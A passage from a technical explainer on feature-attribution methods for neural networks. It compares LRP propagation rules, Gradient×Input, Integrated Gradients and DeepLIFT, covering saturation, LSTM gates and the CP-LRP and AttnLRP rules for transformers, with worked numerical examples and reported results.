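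The proof works down from the output one layer at a time. Suppose that every unit j in a layer has a relevance equal to its output aⱼ times gⱼ, the derivative of f with respect to that output. This holds at the top, where the relevance is f and the derivative is 1. With ε at zero, the ε-rule then gives each unit i in the layer below a relevance of

Rᵢ = aᵢ · (sum over j of wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · gⱼ).

The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 for an active ReLU, whose output aⱼ equals the total zⱼ, and 0 for an inactive one. These are also the slopes of ReLU, so the expression in brackets is the chain rule for the derivative of f with respect to aᵢ. The relevance of unit i is therefore also its output times the derivative of f with respect to that output. Repeating the step down to the embeddings gives Gradient×Input. Max pooling doesn't change this result, because both methods propagate only through the largest value.

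Computing LRP through gradients needs no stabiliser ε, because the denominators that made it necessary cancel out. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, count this as an advantage, since ε is somewhat arbitrary and can add noise or dampen the scores. They also recommend testing LRP software by setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores add up to the logit.

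Because of this equivalence, LRP with the ε-rule has the same hidden zero reference as Gradient×Input, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out. The newsgroup network from the early work on text contains only linear layers, ReLU and max pooling, so its LRP scores differ from Gradient×Input only through the shared biases and the ε of 0.01. Comparing LRP with squared gradients on that network therefore largely compares two ways to use the same derivatives.

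### Where the two methods differ

**Other activation functions.** Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the ε-rule always multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope of each activation function. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, this ratio equals the average slope between zero and the input. At an input of 1, the ratio is 0.76 and the slope is 0.42.

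The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at zero, so its ratio of output to input becomes very large for small inputs. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to give meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspect these large ratios are the reason. GELU, the activation function in BERT, avoids this problem because its ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

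Attention in transformers and gates in recurrent networks multiply two values that both depend on the text. If the values are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and Gradient×Input assigns 6 to each of them, or 12 in total. LRP uses special rules for products that keep the total at 6.

Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden vectors to a standard spread, a step called normalisation. Doubling a vector before this step leaves the result almost unchanged, so the Gradient×Input scores of its entries add up to nearly zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a collapse of relevance and prevents it with an LRP rule that treats the scaling factor as a constant.

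**Other propagation rules.** Bach and colleagues also proposed handling positive and negative contributions separately. The extreme version passes relevance only along positive contributions. In the small network, h1 would get the whole output of 1 and pass it all to "great", leaving "slow" with zero. The total relevance is still conserved, but the map no longer shows that "slow" counted against the class.

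These differences accumulate in real transformers. Arras, Puri and colleagues used LRP and Gradient×Input to explain how language models choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences with distracting nouns of the opposite number. For a standard BERT model, the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 69% of cases with LRP, 29% with Gradient×Input and 8% with random scores. For a small GPT-2 model, the figures were 74%, 26% and 28%, so Gradient×Input did no better than chance. The test assumes that the models rely on the subject, which is reasonable because the researchers used only correct predictions and the other nouns point to the wrong verb form.

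### What LRP needs instead of derivatives

LRP needs the model's weights, the value of every unit in the forward pass, and a propagation rule for every operation, so it cannot be run through an interface that returns only text or scores.

LRP takes more work to implement than gradient saliency because it needs its own propagation rules, while standard software already computes derivatives. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, describe a widely used LRP toolbox for transformers that supports only a few model families and needs a specially modified copy of each model. Their system defines rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. With 47 rules, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 model architectures.

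Even addition poses a practical problem for LRP, which needs both a and b to work out their shares of the relevance of a + b. Software built for gradients doesn't need to store either number, because the derivative of a + b with respect to each is 1. Lee and Millan Arias recover them from values stored elsewhere in the computation. The rule they suggest for addition has a drawback, though. It splits relevance in proportion to absolute size, like the division that made h2 appear to support the output.

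Arras, Puri and colleagues use a shortcut that needs fewer changes to the model. They rewrite its nonlinear layers so that the outputs stay the same but the software treats certain factors as constants. Ordinary Gradient×Input on the rewritten model then gives the LRP scores. On BERT this took roughly half as long as the specialised toolbox.

Bach and colleagues note that LRP also works for activation functions with sudden jumps. Suppose we replace the two ReLUs in the small network with step functions, which return 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. Both hidden units then output 1, and f = 1 − 2 = −1. Step functions have no useful gradient, so the gradient norm, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all give both tokens a score of zero, whereas LRP can still score them.

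LRP gives h1 a relevance of 1 and h2 a relevance of −2. Dividing these in proportion to the same contributions as before gives "great" 4/3 + 4 = 5.33 and "slow" −1/3 − 6 = −6.33, which add up to −1. The leave-one-out scores are 1 and −2, so the LRP scores have the right signs and order but are several times too large in magnitude.

The exaggeration gets worse when a unit is close to its threshold. Lowering the embedding of "slow" from 1 to 0.7 leaves both hidden units on and f at −1. But the total at h2 falls from 1 to 0.1, and the LRP scores grow to about 41 and −42.

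## Saturation: when a token that mattered gets a gradient near zero

A classifier's output is saturated with respect to a token when the token contributed to the output but small changes to the token's embedding no longer affect that output. The token's gradient is then close to zero, and so is its Gradient×Input score. This can happen because the explained output is a probability close to 1, because an activation function inside the network has levelled off, or because other tokens supply the same evidence.

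### Probabilities close to 1

In a two-class model with one logit, the sigmoid function turns that logit into a probability p. The derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. At p = 0.999, a token with a gradient of 4 for the logit therefore has a gradient of about 0.004 for the probability. All the tokens' gradients shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but a confident prediction gets much smaller scores than a doubtful one. With several classes, the gradient of a softmax probability also depends on the gradients of the other logits, so the order can change.

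In a related problem, methods that divide the output among the inputs can give an input a lower score even when its evidence grows. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives the example of a sigmoid applied to x1 + x2. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the probability rises by 0.5 from its value at zero, and x1 gets all of that. If both are 100, the rise is still 0.5 and each input gets 0.25, which is half of x1's earlier score.

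Explaining the logit avoids the factor p(1 − p). This matters most when the output is nearly certain. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how small the loss becomes for such outputs in four language models. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning usually contains the answer. The loss on the final answer tokens (their negative log-probability) was therefore only 0.00009 to 0.0036, which means probabilities of at least 99.6%. The derivative of this loss with respect to the answer's logit is p − 1, so its size is at most about 0.004.

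The study scored attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, rather than tokens. In the models trained to imitate another model, one head out of hundreds accounted for at least 96% of the total importance. The same tiny derivative would also multiply every token's gradient.

Switching to the logit fixes saturation only in the last step of the network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened images from black and found that an image classifier's logits also levelled off. They suspect that gradients saturate once the model has learned the important features well and the input is far from the decision boundary. If so, saturation is most likely when a prediction is confident and correct.

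### A flat activation function

Suppose f = tanh(5x) and a token has the one-number embedding x = 1. The tanh function levels off at 1 for large inputs, so f is about 0.9999 and its derivative is 5·(1 − 0.9999²), or about 0.0009. Gradient×Input therefore gives the token a score of about 0.0009, although removing the token would lower f by 0.9999.

LRP starts with a relevance of 0.9999. The identity rule passes this through tanh unchanged, and the token gets all of it because x is the only input. The ε-rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.9999/5, or about 0.2, even though the slope is near zero. According to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), most versions of LRP use the identity rule even for curved activation functions, so the result isn't specific to the ε-rule.

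### Two words that are each enough

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" uses the network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Suppose f is the "negative" score for the review "The plot is dreadful and the acting is awful". "Dreadful" sets x1 to 1, "awful" sets x2 to 1, and the other words have no effect. The hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0, so f = 1.

Either word alone would also give f = 1, because the hidden unit would compute ReLU(0) = 0. With neither word, f would be 0. Each word's leave-one-out score is therefore zero, even though the two words together account for the entire value of f.

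The gradients are zero because the hidden unit is switched off. LRP also gives both words zero. The output is a bias of 1 plus a contribution of 0 from the hidden unit, so all the relevance goes to the bias. Integrated Gradients from a zero reference raises both words from 0 to 1 together. The hidden unit is active for the first half of the path, where each gradient is 1, and inactive for the second half, where each gradient is 0, so each word gets the average, 0.5.

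| Method | tanh(5x) at x = 1 | "dreadful" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.0009 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, with biases keeping their share | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The zeros correctly measure sensitivity and the effect of removing one word, but not contribution. Leave-one-out would also give zeros, so it can't expose the problem. The map could also mislead a reader by highlighting a trivial word. If another word added 0.1 to f, it would be the only word coloured.

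LRP's result depends on how it treats biases. If it divides the bias equally among the inputs, as in the newsgroup experiments of Arras and colleagues, the hidden unit gets a relevance of 1 and passes 0.5 to each word. This result is largely luck, because the unit gets the whole bias only when it is alone in its layer. A second hidden unit would get half the bias even if it had no effect on the output.

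### Does LRP suffer from saturation?

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" argues that Gradient×Input does not solve the saturation problem and that LRP is equivalent to Gradient×Input up to a scaling factor. Its experiments tested Gradient×Input instead of LRP because the researchers knew of no LRP software for graphics processors. Lyu and colleagues also write in their survey that LRP "still suffers from the saturation problem".

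The equivalence holds only for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, as Shrikumar and colleagues stated in their earlier paper. Yet Lyu and colleagues introduce saturation using sigmoid and tanh, to which the equivalence doesn't apply. Their claim holds for the review with two decisive words but not for tanh(5x).

Sundararajan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in their paper on Integrated Gradients, arguing that LRP avoids flat regions because it effectively takes a large step from a baseline. They test for a property called sensitivity, which Lyu and colleagues call input sensitivity in their survey. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

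Gradients fail on their example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2 but is flat at x = 2. The ε-rule fails there too if the bias keeps its share of the relevance, because the hidden unit's output is zero, but it meets the requirement on tanh(5x). In the two-word review, changing either word alone to zero leaves f at 1, so a map of zeros does not violate the requirement.

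We can predict the failures better by looking at the unit the evidence passes through. Gradients miss the evidence when the unit's slope is near zero, whereas the ε-rule misses it when the unit's output is zero. Both methods therefore fail at an inactive ReLU, which has zero slope and zero output, but only gradients fail at a tanh near its maximum, where the slope is near zero and the output is near 1. This means LRP can handle redundant evidence in some networks. For example, if f = tanh(5·(x1 + x2)) and both inputs are 1, removing one word lowers f by only 0.00009, but LRP still gives each word about 0.5.

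### DeepLIFT and the cost of a reference

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" proposes DeepLIFT as a remedy. DeepLIFT runs the network on a reference input and records the output of every unit. It then distributes the difference between the actual and reference outputs among the tokens. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each activation function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

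The hidden unit's input falls from 1 at the zero reference to −1 for the two-word review, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying this by the weights below and above the unit, both −1, gives 0.5 for each word, as with Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT succeeds here because it compares the unit's output with its output when the words are absent, whereas the ε-rule in effect compares it with zero.

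DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs one per step. But DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out.

The scores from both methods depend on the reference. If the reference is 0.5 for both words, the reference output is already 1, so there is no difference to divide and both words get zero again. If it is −1 for both, the reference output is −2 and each word gets 1.5. The DeepLIFT paper advises users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and for DNA it averages over references made by shuffling the sequence. Shuffling would not work for a text classifier that ignores word order, because the shuffled review gives the same output and the scores must add up to zero.

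Flat regions can affect Integrated Gradients even with a sensible reference. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) splits the path at the point where the logit has made 90% of its total change. For one image classifier, this point came on average 28% of the way along. The rest of the path accounted for 10% of the change in the logit, yet its scores were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part, measured by their norm. These scores were noisy and mostly cancelled out in the sum, so completeness didn't reveal the problem. The researchers recommend plotting the output along the path and comparing the full-path scores with those from the unsaturated part alone.

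*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that Integrated Gradients can also give too little credit to tokens in language models if the path runs through nearly flat regions. Completeness limits this error, since the scores can't all be near zero when the output differs from the reference output, but an individual token can still get too little credit.

### Saturated attention weights

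Attention uses softmax to turn each position's score into a weight, so flat regions can also occur in the middle of a transformer. The derivative of a weight s with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), which is about 0.001 whether the weight is 0.999 or 0.001. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For α = 0.001 that is about 7, and the gradient at the starting point gives little information about the effect of such a large change.

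Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found the effect in Pythia-12B, a language model. They replaced the values of individual components with values from another prompt and compared the true effects with gradient estimates. The estimates badly underestimated the effects of many important queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores. Many of these errors involved large changes in attention weights. Computing the new weights exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, greatly reduced these errors and added less compute than two forward passes.

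Redundant evidence can also hide inside attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first score moves weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. They show that the gradient for the score of position j is

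sⱼ · (sum over k of sₖ·(gⱼ − gₖ)),

where s is an attention weight and g is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Positions that supply the same information have equal g, so their terms vanish. Softmax is not flat here, since s(1 − s) is at its maximum of 0.25.

Edin and colleagues report that this happens in all the inputs and language models they tested. Their fix flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so that positions with different values contribute and the gradient doesn't vanish. Combined with two other changes to the backward pass, it gave more faithful token scores than existing gradient methods on tasks that included sentiment classification.

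Tokens with redundant values keep some of their gradient, because attention also passes gradients through the values. In the example, raising either value of 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.05. LRP's treatment of saturated attention depends on its propagation rule for softmax.

### LSTM gates

An LSTM is a recurrent network that uses gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, to control what enters, stays in and leaves its memory. A sigmoid computes each gate, and its slope is only about 0.001 when the gate is at 0.999. Information still passes through the gate almost intact, but very little gradient flows back through the sigmoid to the words that opened the gate. This saturation occurs in practice, since *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports that the gates of LSTM language models trained on natural language cluster tightly around discrete values.

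"Gradients of Counterfactuals" found saturation in an LSTM language model by scaling the embeddings of ten words from zero to their actual values. In nearly all of 20 passages, the probability of the next word levelled off before the embeddings reached those values. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, smaller in magnitude than the 0.0054 for "claimed", but Integrated Gradients scored "more" higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.19. Saturation in the final softmax can't explain the tiny gradients, because 0.53 is far from 1.

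Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand so that the correct explanation was known. One network reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. Its tanh units are so saturated that plain gradients, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all assigned zero to every bracket. LRP highlighted the matching opening bracket whenever there was one. Integrated Gradients probably failed because the output changes so close to the zero reference that the change fell between its steps.

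In another of Hao's networks, LRP failed and Gradient×Input worked. The network checks whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s by adding to its memory for each "a" and subtracting the same amount for each "b". Whenever the counts are equal, the memory returns to zero, and LRP gave a score of zero to every letter up to that point. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients correctly gave positive scores to "a" and negative scores to "b".

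Hao then varied how saturated the gates were. With gates at 0.982, the memory did not return exactly to zero, and LRP blanked out such stretches in 0.2% of test strings. The figure rose to 22.0% with gates at 0.999 and to 99.8% with gates almost exactly at 1. The version with gates at 0.982 classified 90.1% of the strings correctly, while the other two made no errors.

DeepLIFT can fail on networks with gates, because gates multiply two values that both depend on the text. Ancona and colleagues show that its scores then need not add up to the difference in output, and found that it did not give meaningful results for recurrent networks with such gates. Integrated Gradients scores still add up to the difference in output for these networks.

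## Propagation rules for recurrent networks and transformers

Products are a problem for LRP, as they are for DeepLIFT. The ε-rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum in proportion to their values, but a product has no terms to compare, and setting either factor to zero removes the whole product. Conservation fixes the total relevance of the two factors but not how to split it between them. In networks with gates or attention, a poor split can ruin the relevance map.

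### Four rules for LSTM gates

At each token, an LSTM's memory cell computes:

- **New content**: z = tanh(a weighted sum of the token's embedding and the previous outputs)
- **Input, forget and output gates**: i, f and o, each the sigmoid of its own weighted sum of the same numbers
- **Memory**: c = i·z + f·(previous c)
- **Output**: y = o·tanh(c)

Processing each token therefore involves three products, each of a gate and another value, called the signal. The ε-rule covers the weighted sums and the identity rule covers tanh and sigmoid, so only these products need a new rule.

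Researchers have tried four rules for propagating relevance through the product of a gate and a signal. In the table, g is the gate's value, s is the signal's value and R is the relevance of their product. The example uses g = 0.9, s = −0.8 and R = −0.72.

| Rule | Gate gets | Signal gets | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0 | −0.72 |
| Proportional | g/(g + s) · R | s/(g + s) · R | −6.48 | 5.76 |
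| Absolute | as proportional, with absolute values of g and s | as proportional, with absolute values of g and s | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Half each | R/2 | R/2 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The proportional rule gives the signal relevance that has the wrong sign and is eight times too large here, because g + s is only 0.1. The rule copies the ε-rule, although the network multiplies g and s instead of adding them. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that, on a sentiment classifier, this rule needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for numerical stability, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

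*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed signal-take-all for LSTMs and for GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network. The intuition is that gates control how much information passes but are not information themselves. The drawback is that a word whose only effect was to open or close a gate gets no relevance through it. The other three rules pass the gate's share of the relevance back through the sigmoid to the tokens that set the gate.

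Signal-take-all also determines how relevance fades over time. In a simplified LSTM whose new content depends only on the current token, stored content gets relevance in proportion to its original size times the product of all the forget gates since then. With forget gates of 0.9, content from ten steps back keeps about 35% of its weight, just as it does in the forward pass.

"Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs" also suggests changing the network to suit LRP. One version fixes the forget gate at 1 and allows only positive new content, so that the memory never shrinks and contributions never cancel. That would prevent the failure in Hao's letter-counting network, where LRP gave zeros whenever the memory returned to zero. But it requires training a new model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

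### An arithmetic test of the gate rules

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the four rules on a task where the correct relevance scores are known. The input is a sequence of pairs, each with a number in one slot and zero in the other. The number is in the first slot at two random steps and in the second slot at all other steps. The network must add the two first-slot numbers and ignore the rest. For example, (0, 0.7), (0.6, 0), (0, −0.9), (−0.8, 0) should give 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The relevance of each of these two numbers should then equal the number, and all other steps should get zero.

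The design has no separate markers for the two important steps, because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. The numbers lie between 0.5 and 1 in absolute value. In a second task, all numbers are positive and the network must subtract the later number from the earlier one, which requires it to keep track of their order.

The networks were LSTMs with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters each. The researchers trained 50 of them per task on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All had a mean squared error below 0.0001, so the researchers could attribute bad scores to the explanation method rather than the network.

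The table shows the average correlation between relevance and the true numbers, and the share of total absolute relevance that went to the two important steps. For subtraction, the correlation with the later number should be −100%.

| Method | Addition: earlier number | Addition: later number | Addition: share | Subtraction: earlier number | Subtraction: later number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
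| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.95% | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 1.2% | −23.0% | 15.1% |
| LRP, half each | 29.0% | 51.5% | 54.1% | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Gradient×Input | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.7% | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |

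Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would give the two important steps about 15% together. The proportional and absolute rules did little better, even though they conserve relevance as signal-take-all does, so conservation doesn't guarantee a useful map.

Leave-one-out, which here replaced a pair with zeros, worked for addition but not for subtraction. Arras and colleagues suspect that a missing number disrupted the networks' predictions because every training input had contained two.

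Gradient×Input did almost as well as signal-take-all. This is unsurprising, since the networks had learned a nearly linear function, and for a linear function the derivative times the input is the input's exact contribution. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about gate rules but little about whether LRP is better than Gradient×Input. Arras and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient check.

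Some earlier comparisons left out the gate rule, signal-take-all. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary derivatives for the products in recurrent networks, which breaks conservation, so Arras and colleagues consider that study's LRP results for those networks inconclusive. When researchers added signal-take-all to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, its scores became about as good as LRP's.

### Negation in a sentiment classifier

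Arras and colleagues also applied signal-take-all to an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They grouped short phrases by the class the network predicted and averaged each word's relevance.

In 213 phrases like "not good", relevance for the negative class averaged 2.5 for "not" and −1.4 for the positive word. In 1,745 phrases like "not very good", the averages were 2.7 for "not", −0.3 for "very" and −2.0 for the positive word. So a negation can receive most of the relevance even when gates receive none, presumably because it also affects the signals. In 347 phrases like "very good", relevance for the very positive class averaged 1.1 for "very" and 4.5 for the positive word.

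The maps also suggested explanations for errors. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the map indicated that the network had not taken "never" into account. Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed "never".

### Attention and LayerNorm

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies one token's query by every key to get matching scores, which softmax turns into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Attention therefore contains two products in which both factors depend on the text: query times key, and attention weight times value.

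LayerNorm normalises a vector by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation:

y = (x − mean) / √(Var + ε)

Layer normalization then applies a learned scale and shift. The small constant ε is part of the network, not LRP's stabiliser. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square.

### Why Gradient×Input breaks conservation in transformers

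Ali and colleagues analyse Gradient×Input as if it were an LRP method. The chain rule turns it into a propagation rule for any layer with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · Rⱼ

They then check, layer by layer, whether the relevance of the inputs adds up to the relevance of the outputs. A quick way to derive their results is to multiply all of a layer's inputs by a common factor t. The sum of the Gradient×Input scores equals the derivative of f with respect to t at t = 1. The outputs of a linear layer without biases are proportional to t, so the total relevance stays the same, while a product of two inputs is proportional to t², so the total doubles.

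**LayerNorm.** The same calculation gives the size of the relevance collapse in LayerNorm. With the mean already subtracted, the output for the scaled inputs is t·x/√(t²·Var + ε). Its derivative at t = 1 is y times 1 − Var/(Var + ε), which gives

(sum of input relevance) = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) · (sum of output relevance).

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives ε = 0.000001 and a variance of 1 as common values. With these values, about a millionth of the total relevance remains, so the paper's figure of a 99% loss is too low.

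The individual scores need not be zero, because positive and negative ones can cancel. Suppose RMSNorm receives the vector (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5, and outputs (0.2, 1.4). If f is the second output, Gradient×Input gives −0.028 to the first number and 0.028 to the second. The derivative of f with respect to the second number is small because raising the 7 also raises the divisor.

**Attention.** Doubling all the token vectors doubles the values but quadruples the matching scores, which changes the attention weights too. Ali and colleagues prove that

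(sum of input relevance) = (sum of output relevance) + 2 · (sum over outputs of Cov(q, x) · ∂f/∂y),

where Cov(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores q and the token vectors x, with the attention weights as probabilities. They treat the step from token vectors to values as a separate linear layer. The extra term vanishes if the scores and vectors are unrelated, but this is unlikely because the scores are computed from the vectors.

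For example, suppose a query token attends to two other tokens with one-number vectors of 4 and 0. The matching scores are 1.1 and 0, so the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. If f is this output, Gradient×Input assigns about 3.8 to the token with the vector of 4 and 0.8 to the query token. These add up to about 4.6, although the output is 3.

In a real network, some attention heads would therefore get too much relevance and others too little. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the output for two trained transformers. For the one that classifies images of digits, the sums from Gradient×Input were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

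### CP-LRP: treating weights and scaling factors as constants

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. Their method, CP-LRP (conservative propagation), then needs only the ε-rule with ε at zero. For an attention head with output yⱼ and weights pᵢⱼ, the rule is

Rᵢ = sum over j of xᵢ·pᵢⱼ / (sum over k of xₖ·pₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

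For LayerNorm, the divisor cancels out, and only the subtraction of the mean affects the shares. With N numbers in the mean, the rule is

Rᵢ = sum over j of xᵢ·(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / (sum over k of xₖ·(δₖⱼ − 1/N)) · Rⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

Users can apply these formulas without programming them. As in the shortcut that Arras, Puri and colleagues use, they mark the attention weights and the divisors as constants, with one command wherever these occur, and then run ordinary Gradient×Input. Ali and colleagues found that this took 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient×Input, because the software computes fewer derivatives.

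In the attention example, CP-LRP assigns 3 to the token with the vector of 4 and nothing to the query token. In the RMSNorm example, it assigns the whole 1.4 to the 7. CP-LRP treats attention weights the way signal-take-all treats gates, and Ali and colleagues cite earlier LSTM work in support. On their trained models, the scores added up to nearly the output, and they attribute the small gaps to biases. Most of the improvement in their deletion tests came from the LayerNorm rule, not the attention rule.

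Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative logits and collected the relevance of names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the output most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the names that pushed it most strongly towards negative.

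### AttnLRP: sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP explains only part of attention. It assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so a token gets no relevance for directing attention to another token. AttnLRP therefore adds rules for the steps that CP-LRP treats as constant.

**Products.** Each factor gets half. If either factor were zero, the product would be zero, so the two play the same role. For an output O computed from attention weights A and values V, the ε-rule first divides relevance among the terms of the sum, and each term then splits its share equally:

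R(Aⱼᵢ) = sum over p of Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / (2·Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

Here, j is the query's position, i is the position that supplies the value and p is a dimension of the value vector. The rule for V has the same form but sums over j. The same rules apply to the product of queries and keys.

**Softmax.** If sᵢ is the attention weight that softmax computes from the score xᵢ, then

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · sum over j of R(sⱼ)).

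This rule is Gradient×Input applied to softmax alone, and it does not pass on all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because softmax outputs 1/N for each of N inputs even when they are all zero. They treat this output as a hidden bias and assign it the remaining relevance.

**Normalisation.** The division in LayerNorm or RMSNorm passes relevance through unchanged, as in CP-LRP.

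In the attention example, the output of 3 splits into 1.5 for the value and 1.5 for the attention weight. Softmax passes on 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5), or about 0.4, which the query and key share equally.

| Method | Token with vector 4 | Query token | Sum over tokens | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 | – |
| CP-LRP | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | – |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

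AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax, but this does not solve saturation. If one attention weight is close to 1 and receives nearly all the relevance, the two terms in the softmax rule cancel and the attention scores receive almost no relevance. The terms also cancel in Edin and colleagues' example of redundant evidence, where the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. AttnLRP assigns each of the two informative tokens 0.25 through its value, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the hidden bias, whereas CP-LRP assigns each token 0.5.

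AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, although the same rule did very badly on LSTM gates. One likely reason it did badly there is that the LSTM version passed on the gate's entire share through the sigmoid, even though a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. AttnLRP's softmax rule does not pass on the corresponding part.

Achtibat and colleagues tried two alternatives on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One passes all relevance straight through softmax, and the other divides the hidden bias equally among the matching scores. Both conserve relevance, but their token scores grew to around 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. The growth starts when a matching score of about zero gets substantial relevance, because the ε-rule in the next step back divides by that score.

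Achtibat and colleagues also tested how often the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer to a question about a text. For Flan-T5-XL, which uses standard attention layers, the figures were 94% for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP. For Mixtral 8x7b, which uses a softmax to choose among several sub-networks in each layer, they were 96% and 50%. This suggests that treating products and softmax as constants lowers accuracy more in networks that also use them outside attention. The test assumes that the model relied on the answer itself, which they concede is not entirely accurate.

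Both approaches remain in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that process images and text, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of them to forecasting models, implemented as Gradient×Input with modified derivatives. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a method for image transformers that, like CP-LRP, sends relevance only through the values. *HiLRP* (2026), also for image transformers, combines the two approaches by splitting a product's relevance equally between its factors but treating the denominators in softmax and LayerNorm as constants.

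### Relevance for token positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need extra information about each token's position. BERT adds a learned position vector to each embedding. Many newer language models, including Llama, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to positional information.

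Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair made up of a token and a position. Where the network adds a position vector P to an embedding E, the ε-rule divides the relevance of the sum:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

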